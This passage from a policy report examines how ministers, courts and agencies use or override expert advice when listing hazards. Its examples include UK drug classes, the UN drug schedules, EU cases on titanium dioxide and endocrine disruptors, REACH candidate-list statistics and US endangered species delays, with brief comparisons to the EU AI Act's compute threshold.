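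A plain average gives the intensity of the pleasure a drug produces (one of the measures of dependence) the same weight as the damage it does over years of use. Nutt, King and Phillips tried to improve on this in a second *Lancet* study in 2010. The scorers were members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which Nutt had set up after his dismissal, and two outside specialists. At a one-day workshop, they scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others.

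The group then weighted the criteria by a method called swing weighting. They judged how much the gap between no harm and the most harmful drug on one criterion, such as deaths, mattered compared with the same gap on another, such as crime. They converted these judgments into weights that add up to 1. A drug's total is the sum of its 16 scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

| Drug | Harm score, 2010 | UK class in 2010 |
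|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Not controlled |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Not controlled |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Benzodiazepines | 15 | C |
| Khat | 9 | Not controlled |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The correlation between the scores and the legal classes was 0.04, or practically nothing.

One objection is that the weights are value judgements. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a drug kills, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many burglaries are as bad as a death. The ranking depends on such choices. Alcohol's 72 points consist of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, while heroin's 55 consist of 34 and 21. Alcohol is therefore more than twice as bad as heroin if the law should protect people only from what others do, but crack, heroin and methamphetamine all rank above alcohol if the law should protect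 users only from themselves.

Nutt, King and Phillips accepted that weighting needs judgement, but reported that only large changes in the weights altered the ranking much. The published totals support this for the top two places. Heroin would overtake alcohol only if harm to users counted for about three times as much as it did, relative to harm to others. This only partly answers the objection, because the small group that set the weights also supplied the scores.

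Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), writing in *Addiction*, went further and disputed whether a single ranking of harm could guide drug laws. Some of heroin's harm comes from the ban itself, which leads to contaminated supplies and to crime to pay illegal prices. Alcohol's score is high partly because alcohol is legal and many people drink it. A score therefore describes a drug's harm under its present law and can't show what would happen under a different one. This seems a stronger objection than the one about weights, though it doesn't justify the existing classes, which Parliament said were based on harm.

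### Khat and other countries' bans

Khat is a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant. In Britain most of its users came from Somali, Yemeni, Ethiopian and Kenyan communities. In ACMD's *Khat* (2013), the "overwhelming majority" of the council advised against controlling it. The council found that khat might be linked to various social problems, but it couldn't conclude that khat caused any harm other than liver damage.

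The Home Secretary, Theresa May, banned khat anyway, calling the decision "finely balanced". Her best argument, made to Parliament in *Khat*, was that the rest of northern Europe had already banned the drug, so Britain risked becoming the hub from which smugglers supplied it. Seizures of khat on its way to the Netherlands had grown since the Dutch ban earlier that year. The council had thought re-export likely but couldn't measure it, and agreed that the matter was for ministers. May's argument had some evidence behind it, but that evidence was about the effects of other countries' laws rather than the effects of khat. One country's ban can therefore give its neighbours a reason to ban a drug, however harmful or harmless it is.

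May also argued that research might have missed harm that families and local authorities could see. That is possible, but the same argument would justify banning almost anything that researchers had neglected. In a letter to the council, which the UK government published, she wrote that she was not rejecting its assessment. Khat became a Class C drug in June 2014, which ended a legal import trade that had supported farmers in Kenya.

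### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic that cooks also use to whip cream. Since 2016, supplying it for people to get high had been illegal, but possessing it had not. ACMD's *Nitrous oxide* (2023) advised leaving the law as it was. The council thought the harms were too small to justify control under the 1971 Act, the penalties would be disproportionate, and the burden on hospitals, caterers and researchers could be large. It counted 56 deaths involving the gas in England and Wales over two decades, compared with 2,041 for benzodiazepines, which were in Class C.

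The council had evidence that heavy use of nitrous oxide can disable vitamin B12 and damage the spinal cord. One London hospital trust saw 32 patients with symptoms of nerve damage from the gas in 2022, up from four in 2020. But the council found no substantive evidence linking the gas to anti-social behaviour.

Anti-social behaviour was nonetheless central to the government's case. In *Nitrous oxide*, his letter to the council, the policing minister, Philp (2023), cited anecdotal reports, complaints from police officers and MPs, and the number of young people using the gas. He said he had full confidence in the council's advice and acknowledged the lack of high-quality evidence. Nitrous oxide became a Class C drug on 8 November 2023. The UK government's *Nitrous oxide ban* (2023) explains that possession is an offence only if someone is likely to inhale the gas wrongfully, so cooks and dentists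 can still use it.

Use among people aged 16 to 24 then fell from 3.3% in the year to March 2024 to 1.3% a year later, ONS found. In the House of Lords, a Home Office minister credited the new law with lowering use and reported 242 convictions for supply in a year, according to Hansard (2026). The law may well have helped, but it can't explain most of the overall decline, because use in this age group had already dropped from 8.7% just before the pandemic to 3.9% in 2021/22, before possession was banned.

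Harm has not clearly fallen along with use. *Bigger canisters, bigger harms*, published by the drug-reform campaign site TalkingDrugs, reports that the number of children in treatment for misusing solvents and inhalants rose from 329 in 2021/22 to 919 in 2024/25. That category includes substances other than nitrous oxide, and treatment numbers can rise because access to help has improved. Still, specialists interviewed for The Londoners' *Nitrous oxide popularity plummeting but its harms persist, data shows* hadn't seen harm decline either. One possible explanation is that casual users stopped while heavy users carried on with larger canisters. Philp promised in *Government response* to assess the effects of the change.

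### How good was the ministers' case?

The best defence of all three decisions is that ministers were answering a wider question than the council. A drug's class affects policing and public understanding of the law, and the council may not consider either. Someone has to consider these effects, and voters can remove a Home Secretary. A minister would also be wrong to ignore the people who enforce the law. In 2008, the police chiefs' association wanted cannabis in Class B partly because it believed the move to Class C had helped the illegal market grow.

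Precaution is also a respectable reason when harm may take years to appear, and later research gave some support to Smith and to the minority on the council who were worried. Di Forti and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, compared patients at 11 sites in Europe and Brazil with people from the same areas. Daily users of strong cannabis had nearly five times the odds of a psychotic disorder of people who had never used cannabis. A study of this kind can't prove cause, and this one didn't test whether a five-year maximum sentence prevents psychosis.

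Ministers used precaution only to justify stricter controls. They rejected advice not to tighten controls on three drugs and to move ecstasy to a lower class, but when the council recommended banning the stimulant mephedrone in 2010, they banned it within three weeks. The 2004 decision on cannabis is the main exception. Criminal penalties can also do harm, including to the young people whom ministers want to protect. In the Lords debate, Baroness Winterton raised the concern that fear of prosecution stops them from seeking help.

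The duty to consult still put the evidence on the public record before each decision, so anyone can see that Smith quoted half of a poll. Ministers also took up much of the council's other advice, and Philp agreed to its request to consult on legitimate uses of nitrous oxide. He met the chair and gave written reasons, in line with the 2010 principles.

But those reasons didn't have to meet any particular standard. May wrote in 2013 that the government was "entitled and expected to take a broader view", and Philp used almost the same words ten years later. A minister could give that reason for any decision. A duty to follow advice would prevent this, but it would also let unelected experts decide matters such as police priorities, on which they have no special knowledge. Most scientific bodies can only advise, including the AI Act's scientific panel, whose alerts do not bind the Commission.

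### The UN's drug lists

The international system gives experts more power than Britain's does. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the WHO assesses a drug through its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists, and recommends where to list it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member countries, then votes. Under this treaty, a simple majority of those voting is enough. The commission can accept or reject the recommendation, but it can't substitute its own listing as May did with khat.

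In January 2019 the WHO recommended taking cannabis out of Schedule IV, the list for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, where it sat beside heroin. The WHO's expert committee had found that cannabis had medical uses and didn't carry comparable risks. Cannabis would still be strictly controlled under Schedule I. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs put off the vote until 2 December 2020, when it accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with Ukraine abstaining. If one country in favour had voted against, the proposal would have failed on a tie. The commission rejected the WHO's other cannabis proposals, including one to exempt certain preparations of cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis that doesn't make people high.

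The most recent dispute is about coca leaf, which people in the Andes have chewed for thousands of years. Jelsma (2026) writes in *The World Health Organization coca review* that the leaf contains less than 1% cocaine and has a mild effect like that of coffee. It is nevertheless in Schedule I, along with cocaine. Bolivia asked for a review in 2023, and Colombia later backed the request. The WHO reported that the expert committee recommended no change in October 2025 and that the commission left the existing controls in place in 2026.

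The committee decides by consensus and normally postpones a decision if it can't agree. A WHO representative told a meeting in December that no member had dissented on coca, according to CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025). The committee based its decision mainly on how easily people can turn the leaf into cocaine. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, object that the committee found no evidence that the leaf itself does meaningful harm to public health, and they dispute its reading of the rule on conversion. Another participant at the December meeting asked for evidence that listing the leaf prevented illegal cocaine production.

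The treaty allows a substance to be listed if people can convert it into a controlled drug, and cocaine is made from coca leaf. The committee was therefore applying a criterion that doesn't require the leaf itself to be harmful. Bolivia's problem was that criterion and how the experts interpreted it, so requiring governments to follow scientific advice would not have changed the result.

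## Titanium dioxide and endocrine disruptors: EU delegated acts in court

British ministers could overrule their drug advisers for almost any reason they were willing to publish. The European Commission has less freedom when it changes a list by delegated act, which is also how it can change the AI Act's compute threshold. In 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed the annulment of a delegated act that had listed titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen, because the expert opinion behind it had left out a relevant factor. Ten years earlier, a lower EU court had ruled against the Commission for failing to adopt a delegated act on endocrine disruptors. Companies brought the titanium dioxide case, but only a government or an EU institution could realistically have brought the endocrine disruptor case.

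### Classifying a white pigment

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. The EU's 2008 CLP Regulation governs how chemicals are classified and labelled. A national authority or a company proposes a hazard class, as the law firm ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* (2025) explains. The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. These classes describe hazard rather than risk. Other laws, such as the EU's cosmetics rules, attach consequences to them.

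In May 2016 the French safety agency, ANSES, proposed putting inhaled titanium dioxide in category 1B. ECHA's committee thought the evidence supported only category 2 and adopted that opinion by consensus on 14 September 2017, according to the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The Commission invited public comments on a draft for four weeks in early 2019 and adopted the delegated regulation on 4 October that year. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked it, and it appeared in the EU's official journal on 18 February 2020, the date the judgment gives for its adoption.

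The new entry for titanium dioxide covered powders in which at least 1% consists of breathable particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The Commission added a note that the danger arises when someone inhales so much dust that the lungs can no longer clear it properly. Labelling became compulsory on 1 October 2021.

The paint and pigment industries fought the classification. The American Coatings Association said it had argued against the measure since 2017. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the consumer campaign group foodwatch accused industry lobbies of putting heavy pressure on the authorities throughout the process and of withholding information about the pigment's smallest particles. Little public evidence shows what this pressure achieved before 2020. The committee chose a lower category than France wanted, but the Commission then adopted the category its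 experts recommended, despite the industry's objections. The expert advice explains the listing fairly well up to that point.

Industry did better in court. CWS Powder Coatings, a German company, sued the Commission in 2020, as did other makers, importers and users of the pigment. Cefic, the chemical industry association, and paint makers' associations from Europe, Britain and the United States supported some of them. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden supported the Commission in some or all of the cases, and so did ECHA, Parliament and the Council.

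### The density error

The committee relied mainly on one experiment, known as the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. Cells in the lungs normally clear dust by swallowing the particles. If animals breathe so much dust that this system fails, the tumours may result from the overload and be weak evidence about the substance itself. The committee therefore used the Morrow calculation to check how overloaded the rats' lungs had been, and decided that the overload was acceptable.

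The calculation depends on the volume of the dust, which researchers work out by dividing its weight by its density. The committee used the density of single particles of titanium dioxide. But very small particles tend to clump together, and a clump is less dense than its particles because it contains gaps. If the clumps were half as dense as single particles, the same weight of dust would fill twice as much of the lung. Using the higher density could therefore make an overloaded lung look acceptable.

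The General Court, which hears this kind of case first, annulled the classification on 23 November 2022. It held that the committee had not considered the clumping or the extra space that clumps occupy, which made its finding on overload implausible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). EU judges call this a "manifest error of assessment". The Commission had made the same error by basing its regulation on the committee's opinion.

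The General Court's second reason was that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the CLP Regulation requires for a carcinogen classification. The judges took this to mean a property that the substance has in and of itself, whereas titanium dioxide was dangerous only as fine dust, and only in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The committee had made this objection easier to raise by describing the effect as not intrinsic "in a classical sense".

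This second reason could have mattered more than the first, because it concerns what a hazard list may contain. Many substances are harmful only in a certain form or above a certain dose, and a hazard class is supposed to leave the question of how much people receive to a later stage. Particle size gave the industry a better argument than dose. If other poorly soluble dusts would cause the same damage, the hazard comes from the size of the particles and has little to do with titanium dioxide.

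### How closely judges should review science

France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, which rules on points of law. They argued that the General Court had replaced the experts' judgement with its own. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, a member of the court who publishes an independent opinion before the judges rule, agreed with them in February 2025. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a commentary that takes the industry's side, quotes her opinion: "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists."

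Ćapeta believed the committee had known about the clumping and had chosen the standard density anyway. She conceded that the committee hadn't clearly explained why, but said a poor explanation didn't prove that the experts had ignored the problem. She thought a court could still intervene if the Commission's choice were scientifically impossible. Kila objects that hardly anyone could prove that.

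Academic lawyers had already criticised the 2022 judgment on similar grounds. In *Out of balance*, Weimer and Morvillo argued that the General Court had gone beyond the limited review that judges should apply to technical decisions. They saw this as part of a longer trend and wanted the EU courts to return to a more deferential approach.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice partly agreed with the critics but upheld the annulment. The General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). But the General Court was right that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. In a passage Kila quotes, the Court of Justice held that nothing in the committee's opinion would have allowed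 a court to conclude that it had taken the clumping into account when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty about the clumping did not justify leaving it out.

The Commission also argued that no single study could be called decisive, because the experts had weighed all the evidence together. The court rejected this argument, saying that experts may give one study more weight than the rest and that calling a study decisive doesn't mean disregarding the other evidence.

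Judges can therefore point out a mistake in a scientific assessment, but they can't supply the right answer. ALTIUS calls the distinction subtle, because finding an error often means engaging with the considerations that determine the right result. The criticism is fair, since a judge who calls clumping a relevant factor has already accepted that it could change the calculation. In this case the judges needed very little science to see that, because it's easy to picture a loose clump taking up more room than a solid lump of the same weight. The distinction will be harder to apply where experts disagree about whether a factor matters at all.

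Ćapeta and the court disagreed mainly about who should bear the consequences when an expert opinion leaves out part of its reasoning. She gave the committee the benefit of the doubt, while the court expected it to explain its reasoning. The court's approach seems to me the better rule for lists, because a committee can explain its choice of density in a paragraph, but a company can't easily disprove reasoning the committee never wrote down.

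 The cost is that careful committees may write longer opinions and take longer over them.

The Court of Justice did not rule on the "intrinsic property" question, because the density error was enough to decide the case. European Coatings incorrectly reported that the court had confirmed the General Court's view that titanium dioxide has no intrinsic carcinogenic properties. Neither court found that the powder is safe. ECHA's committee could look at the Heinrich study again and explain how it dealt with the clumping, although a new classification would probably bring the unanswered question back to court.

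The warning labels stayed in place for almost three years after the 2022 judgment. Under the EU courts' statute, a General Court ruling that annuls a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed.

### The missing criteria for endocrine disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, in principle bars active ingredients with this property. Legislators left the listing criteria to the Commission, and Article 5(3) required it to adopt delegated acts specifying them by 13 December 2013. A separate law on pesticides also needed criteria.

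In the meantime, the biocides law treated an ingredient as an endocrine disruptor if it was suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction. This proxy could miss a chemical that disrupted hormones without causing cancer.

The Commission had drafted criteria by mid-2013. Critics complained that the criteria had no scientific basis and would disrupt the EU's internal market. Pesticide makers, including Bayer and BASF, lobbied against the draft, and in July the Commission's secretary-general, Catherine Day, called for an impact assessment, a study of the likely costs and benefits. The Commission then missed the deadline.

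Sweden had already complained in October that no draft act had appeared, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016). The Commission replied the following February that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden formally called on the Commission to act, was told in May that the work was still going on, and sued on 4 July 2014. France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland joined the case on Sweden's side, as did Parliament and the Council, which had set the deadline.

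The General Court ruled on 16 December 2015 that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to act by the date in the law (General Court of the European Union, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria*, 2015). Criticism of the draft didn't change that. The Commission had a reasonable argument for waiting, because the criteria would decide which products had to leave the market, and officials normally estimate the costs of such a decision before making it. But the regulation didn't require an impact assessment, and even if the Commission had needed one, it would still have had to meet the deadline.

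The judges also held that legislators had already balanced health against trade when they wrote the regulation, so the Commission couldn't revisit that balance while setting technical criteria. It had to base the criteria on scientific data about the hormonal system, without weighing economic considerations. The ruling is about as close as EU law comes to requiring a list to follow the evidence, but it depended on what this regulation had delegated to the Commission.

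### What Parliament blocked

Sweden won the case, but the court could only declare the Commission's failure to act unlawful, not write the criteria itself. The Commission finished its impact assessment, published new drafts in June 2016 and adopted the biocide criteria on 4 September 2017, almost four years late. The criteria require evidence that a chemical causes harm, that it acts on hormones, and that the harm results from that action. Pesticide makers had also wanted the criteria to consider potency, meaning how small a dose is enough to cause harm, but the Commission left it out.

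Parliament let the biocide criteria pass, but on 4 October 2017 it blocked the matching criteria for pesticides, which the Commission had proposed under the older procedure that gives Parliament a similar veto. The draft exempted pesticides designed to disrupt the hormones of pests, such as chemicals that stop insects from moulting. Members of Parliament objected that the Commission had the power to define endocrine disruptors but not to exempt some of them.

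The legislators had kept for themselves the decision to allow products despite what they do, and the exemption rested on an argument for doing that. The argument had some logic, since a chemical that stops one insect from moulting will probably affect other insects too, so strict criteria could rule out a whole type of pesticide. The objection won 389 votes, 13 more than it needed, with 235 against. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the pesticide criteria on 19 April 2018.

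### Who can sue, and how long it takes

Sweden won because Article 5(3) used the word "shall", set a date and attached no conditions. The AI Act also uses "shall" for the duty to update its compute threshold, but only "when necessary" and without a date, so anyone suing over inaction would first have to prove that an update had become necessary.

The EU treaty lets any member state or EU institution sue over a failure to act, but it must first call on the Commission to act and wait two months for it to take a position. The Commission can't stop the case by replying that work is under way, as it tried to do with Sweden. Companies and campaign groups can sue only over a missing act that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them individually, which excludes general criteria for a list.

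Opponents of a listing have an advantage in court that is unrelated to the evidence. Companies can challenge a regulation that affects them directly and needs no further measures to apply it, normally within about two months of publication. A paint maker can therefore sue over a listing it dislikes, but a cancer charity that wants a substance listed has to persuade a government to sue.

Neither route is quick:

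| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide: French proposal to expert opinion | May 2016 to September 2017 | 16 months |
| Expert opinion to adoption by the Commission | September 2017 to October 2019 | 25 months |
| Adoption to publication | October 2019 to February 2020 | 4 months |
| Publication to annulment | February 2020 to November 2022 | 33 months |
| Annulment to the ruling on appeal | November 2022 to August 2025 | 32 months |
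| Endocrine disruptors: missed deadline to Sweden's lawsuit | December 2013 to July 2014 | 7 months |
| Lawsuit to judgment | July 2014 to December 2015 | 17 months |
| Judgment to biocide criteria | December 2015 to September 2017 | 21 months |

The General Court gave Sweden's case priority and ruled a month after the hearing, so 17 months was fast.

A court can uphold a delegated act that rests mainly on one study or on disputed science. But the file has to show that the experts considered each factor that could have changed their conclusion, and the Commission is responsible for any they missed. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise its threshold. If the Commission changed the 10²⁵ threshold without analysing them, its decision would have much the same weakness as the titanium dioxide opinion.

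A court applying this test would probably miss a political deal, though. The Commission could choose a figure to satisfy one government and still defend it in court, as long as the figure was scientifically plausible and the file covered the relevant factors. To win, a challenger would have to prove that the Commission had misused its powers, which is difficult when the bargaining was private.

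## Statistical evidence from the EU's list of substances of very high concern

The disputes over titanium dioxide and endocrine disruptors reached court because someone cared enough to sue. Most listings draw much less attention, and anyone with a theory about bargaining can find a few prominent cases to support it. The EU's list of "substances of very high concern" allows a fairer test, because researchers can compare hundreds of listed chemicals with thousands of unlisted ones. In 2020, nearly half of the listed chemicals had no registered maker or importer in Europe, though this pattern is harder to explain than to observe.

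### From nomination to ban

The list, usually called the candidate list, is part of REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals. Under REACH, any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). A chemical qualifies for the candidate list if it is known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. It also qualifies if it is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things, or if it is extremely persistent and builds up very strongly. Chemicals of equivalent concern, such as endocrine disruptors, can qualify too. All of these criteria concern hazard rather than cost.

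Only a national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can nominate a chemical. The nominator submits a dossier on the chemical's hazards, uses and possible substitutes, and anyone can comment for 45 days. If nobody challenges the dossier, ECHA lists the chemical. Otherwise it goes to the Member State Committee, which has one representative per country, usually from the national chemicals regulator. REACH Online's *TITLE-VII* gives the committee 30 days to agree unanimously. If it can't, the Commission drafts a proposal. A single country can therefore delay a listing but can't veto it, as it could under the Rotterdam Convention.

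Both routes were used in December 2025. The committee agreed to list n-hexane, an ingredient of coatings and cleaning agents, because it damages nerves, while bisphenol AF was added without the committee's involvement, according to EU Transition Pathways' *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*. AIHA's *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026) reports that these additions brought the list to 253 entries. Some entries cover whole groups of chemicals.

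Once a chemical is listed, suppliers have to provide safety data sheets, answer consumers' questions within 45 days and notify ECHA about goods that contain more than 0.1% of it, but they can still sell it. A ban can follow if the Commission moves the chemical to the authorisation list, and companies then need permission for each use after a "sunset date". By law, ECHA must give priority to chemicals that are persistent and toxic, widely used or produced in large volumes. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* reports that the average time from identification to phase-out is about seven years, and that it rose from 6.5 years for chemicals identified in 2008–2010 to 7.7 years for those identified in 2011–2013.

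### Comparing hazard with economic interest

The most detailed statistics come from *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022), which compares the 303 chemicals on the candidate list in February 2020 with all 22,425 chemicals registered under REACH. It also uses two expert lists that apply similar criteria but have no legal force: the SIN list from the campaign group ChemSec, with 999 chemicals, and the Swedish Chemicals Agency's PRIO list, with 1,938.

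To measure hazard, they took the percentage of companies that classified a chemical as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, counted the more severe classes double, and scaled the result from 0 to 1. A separate score covered harm to aquatic life. They measured economic interest by the chemical's tonnage and the number of countries where a company had registered it. They measured scientific knowledge by searching for each chemical's name in 194,018 papers from 36 toxicology journals.

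They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor is related to the odds of being on the list while holding the others constant. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The main results for the comparison with all registered chemicals, 15,169 of which had enough data, were these:

| Difference between two otherwise similar chemicals | Odds of being on the candidate list |
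|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest score for cancer, mutations and reproductive harm | 184 times higher |
| Makers or importers in every country instead of none | 520 times lower |
| No publications instead of a very large number | 46 times lower |

Hazard clearly affects which chemicals are listed. Chemicals on the candidate list averaged 0.29 on the main hazard score, compared with 0.03 for registered chemicals generally. The SIN list's average of 0.37 was significantly higher than the candidate list's, while the PRIO list's 0.32 was not significantly different from it.

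But Coria and colleagues concluded that the most important factor was whether anyone in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) made or imported the chemical. Nobody did for 144 of the 303 chemicals. They suggest that governments had picked "low-hanging fruit", chemicals that are known to be dangerous but whose listing would upset few companies. They also offer the more favourable explanation that governments wanted to stop companies from switching to these chemicals when others were restricted. Such a switch is called "regrettable substitution", and Slunge, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation*, cite examples involving bisphenol A and flame retardants.

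The paper says that its model can't establish causes, but the University of Gothenburg's *Economic interests cloud hazardous chemicals reductions* quotes Gustavsson as saying that the study "clearly shows that economic factors influence what chemicals are included".

### What the 520-fold figure means

The figure of 520 is easy to misread because it compares a chemical that no country makes or imports with one that every country does, and few chemicals are near the second extreme. The model uses the square root of the number of countries, so the same estimate implies that the odds fall about threefold from no countries to one, and about tenfold from none to four. The paper describes the country effect as almost three times as large as the hazard effect, which is the ratio of 520 to 184. But effects on odds multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, which are 6.3 and 5.2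 and differ by only about 20%.

A bigger problem is the comparison group. A chemical appears in the REACH register only if a company has registered it, so practically every chemical in the register has at least one producing country. A chemical with no producing country is almost certainly in the data only because it is on the candidate list. The regression was therefore bound to show a strong link between having no producers and being listed.

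A rough calculation from the published averages supports this. On the square-root scale, listed chemicals averaged 1.04 and registered chemicals 1.36. Without the 144 zeros, listed chemicals would average about 2.0, so those that Europe uses tend to have makers or importers in more countries than the typical registered chemical. The calculation doesn't adjust for hazard or tonnage, but it suggests that the 144 zeros account for much of the effect.

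The comparisons with the expert lists are also mixed. After adjusting for the other factors, Coria and colleagues found that chemicals on the candidate list had lower tonnages than those on the SIN list but were made or imported in more countries. They had higher tonnages than chemicals on PRIO, and the number of countries didn't differ significantly. PRIO isn't fully independent of the candidate list either. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) explains that n-hexane met none of PRIO's own criteria for phase-out and qualified because it was on the candidate list.

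Timing is another difficulty, because the production data come from 2020 but governments began nominating chemicals in 2008. Some companies may have dropped a chemical after it was listed and never registered it. In that case the listing worked, yet the chemical still counts among the 144. Registration also starts at one tonne per company, so an unregistered chemical may be present in smaller amounts. The count of 144 is still striking, but it is better evidence of what is on the list than of why governments put it there.

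### Who nominates what

*Political Economy of Listing of Substances of Very High Concern* (Coria, 2019) examines the nominations to the list. National governments had submitted 155 dossiers by February 2019, and in 104 of them no company in the nominating country made or imported the chemical. A domestic company made or imported the chemical in none of Austria's 14 nominations and 5 of Sweden's 26, compared with 22 of Germany's 49 and 10 of the Netherlands' 18.

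The paper gives no baseline for the two-thirds figure. About 80% of the nominated chemicals had makers or importers in five countries or fewer, so Austria would usually have had no domestic company to protect, whatever it nominated. To show that countries avoided nominating chemicals made at home, one would need to know how many equally dangerous chemicals each country made and chose not to nominate.

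The comments on the dossiers give a better idea of what a nominator can expect. Industry submitted almost half of them, and only about 8.5% of its comments supported listing. Chemicals with European makers or importers attracted an average of 10.3 opposing comments, compared with 3.8 for those without. In Coria's figures by country, 70% of comments from countries with no maker or importer supported listing, compared with 30% from countries that had one.

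Governments sometimes nominate chemicals that their own companies use. Germany nominated formamide after people found it in children's puzzle mats in 2010. It also nominated several phthalates (chemicals that make plastic flexible) that nobody in Europe produced. The phthalate nominations may have kept companies from replacing one harmful chemical with another, but they may also have helped German companies against foreign competitors, since many had invested in phthalate-free alternatives.

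### How nomination can bias a correct list

Suppose 100 chemicals meet the criteria. European companies make 60 of them, and nobody in Europe makes the other 40. Governments want to avoid trouble, so they nominate 10 of the 60 and 30 of the 40. They also nominate two chemicals that turn out not to meet the criteria. The committee assesses all 42 correctly, rejects the two and lists the rest.

Every entry on this list is scientifically correct, but 75% of the entries are chemicals that nobody in Europe makes, compared with 40% of dangerous chemicals overall. The list omits 50 of the 60 dangerous chemicals that European companies make. An auditor who checked the committee's decisions would find no mistakes, because the committee never saw those 50.

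A dangerous chemical is 4.5 times as likely to reach the list if nobody in Europe makes it. The size of this bias depends only on the nomination rates, which are 75% for chemicals nobody in Europe makes and about 17% for the others, so better toxicology in the committee wouldn't change it.

The real committee's record resembles the one in the example. Only about 6% of dossiers had failed or been withdrawn by 2020, and about 4% ended without full agreement. Those figures could mean that the system works well, or that governments nominate only chemicals they expect to be listed. Governments had plenty of chemicals to nominate, since the Commission estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 had the relevant properties, 900 of them already known.

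Pesticides and biocides don't depend on nomination, because authorities check every active ingredient against similar criteria before approving it. Slunge and colleagues report that at the end of 2022, 12% of approved pesticide ingredients and 14% of approved biocide ingredients were official candidates for replacement, while only 1–2% of registered industrial chemicals had the equivalent status. Most of that gap may have causes other than nomination, since pesticides are designed to kill and the criteria differ somewhat. Still, Slunge and colleagues recommend at least a basic screening of every industrial chemical at registration, which would make it much harder to leave one out without anyone noticing.

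The AI Act's compute threshold avoids this bias for models above it, because nobody has to nominate them. A dangerous model below the threshold is more like a chemical that nobody has nominated, because the Commission has to single it out.

### Interest groups and waiting times in the United States

Opponents who can't keep an item off a list may still be able to delay its listing. The US Endangered Species Act requires the government to list species on scientific grounds, without weighing the cost to landowners. *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List* (Ando 1997) used records from 1990 to 1994 to test whether interest groups still affected the timing. The Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew only about 1% of its proposals, so outcomes varied little, but completed proposals took between 154 and 1,183 days.

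Ando used duration analysis, which estimates how likely a species is to move to the next stage at a given moment if it is still waiting then. The method can include species that were still waiting when the records ended. One analysis covered 371 species that the agency thought it had enough evidence to propose, and another covered 211 proposals containing 563 species.

| Stage | Pressure | Estimated effect on the wait |
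|---|---|---|
| Before proposal | One petition for listing | 1.2 years shorter |
| Before proposal | Local legislator with a pro-environment record on a key subcommittee | 2.6 years shorter |
| Before proposal | Local legislator with a pro-land-use record on a key subcommittee | 1.1 years longer |
| After proposal | One opposing comment | 14 weeks longer |
| After proposal | A public hearing | 6 weeks longer |
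| After proposal | 1,000 supporting comments | 25 weeks shorter |

The estimates for pro-environment legislators and for a first opposing comment are the most reliable. Those for petitions, pro-land-use legislators and hearings are all less than twice their standard errors, so they could more easily be due to chance. Species with the top official priority rating also waited about 1.4 years less than average before the agency proposed them.

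The legislators may not have done anything themselves. Ando points out that their presence on a subcommittee may reflect voters who were already pressuring the agency. Opposing comments can also contain real evidence, such as a study disputing that the animal is a separate species, so officials should take time to read them.

### Lobbying, missing data, workload and cost

Missing data could produce some of the same patterns as lobbying. Slunge and colleagues report that authorities had reached no final conclusion on about 90% of registered industrial chemicals, often because basic information on hazard or exposure was missing. The 46-fold effect of publications may reflect this lack of information. Ando's design handles the problem better because the agency had already judged the evidence sufficient for every species in the first analysis.

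Workload is harder to rule out. A dossier takes time to prepare, so even without lobbying, an understaffed office has good reason to start with well-studied chemicals that nobody will defend. In the United States, the median wait for a species to be listed for protection was 9.1 years between 2000 and 2009, against a legal limit of about two, Missoula Current reports. Petitions had surged while the budget per species fell. A study of 1,338 species led by Emily Puckett, summarised by the Center for Biological Diversity, also found that lawsuits sped up protection for species stuck in the process.

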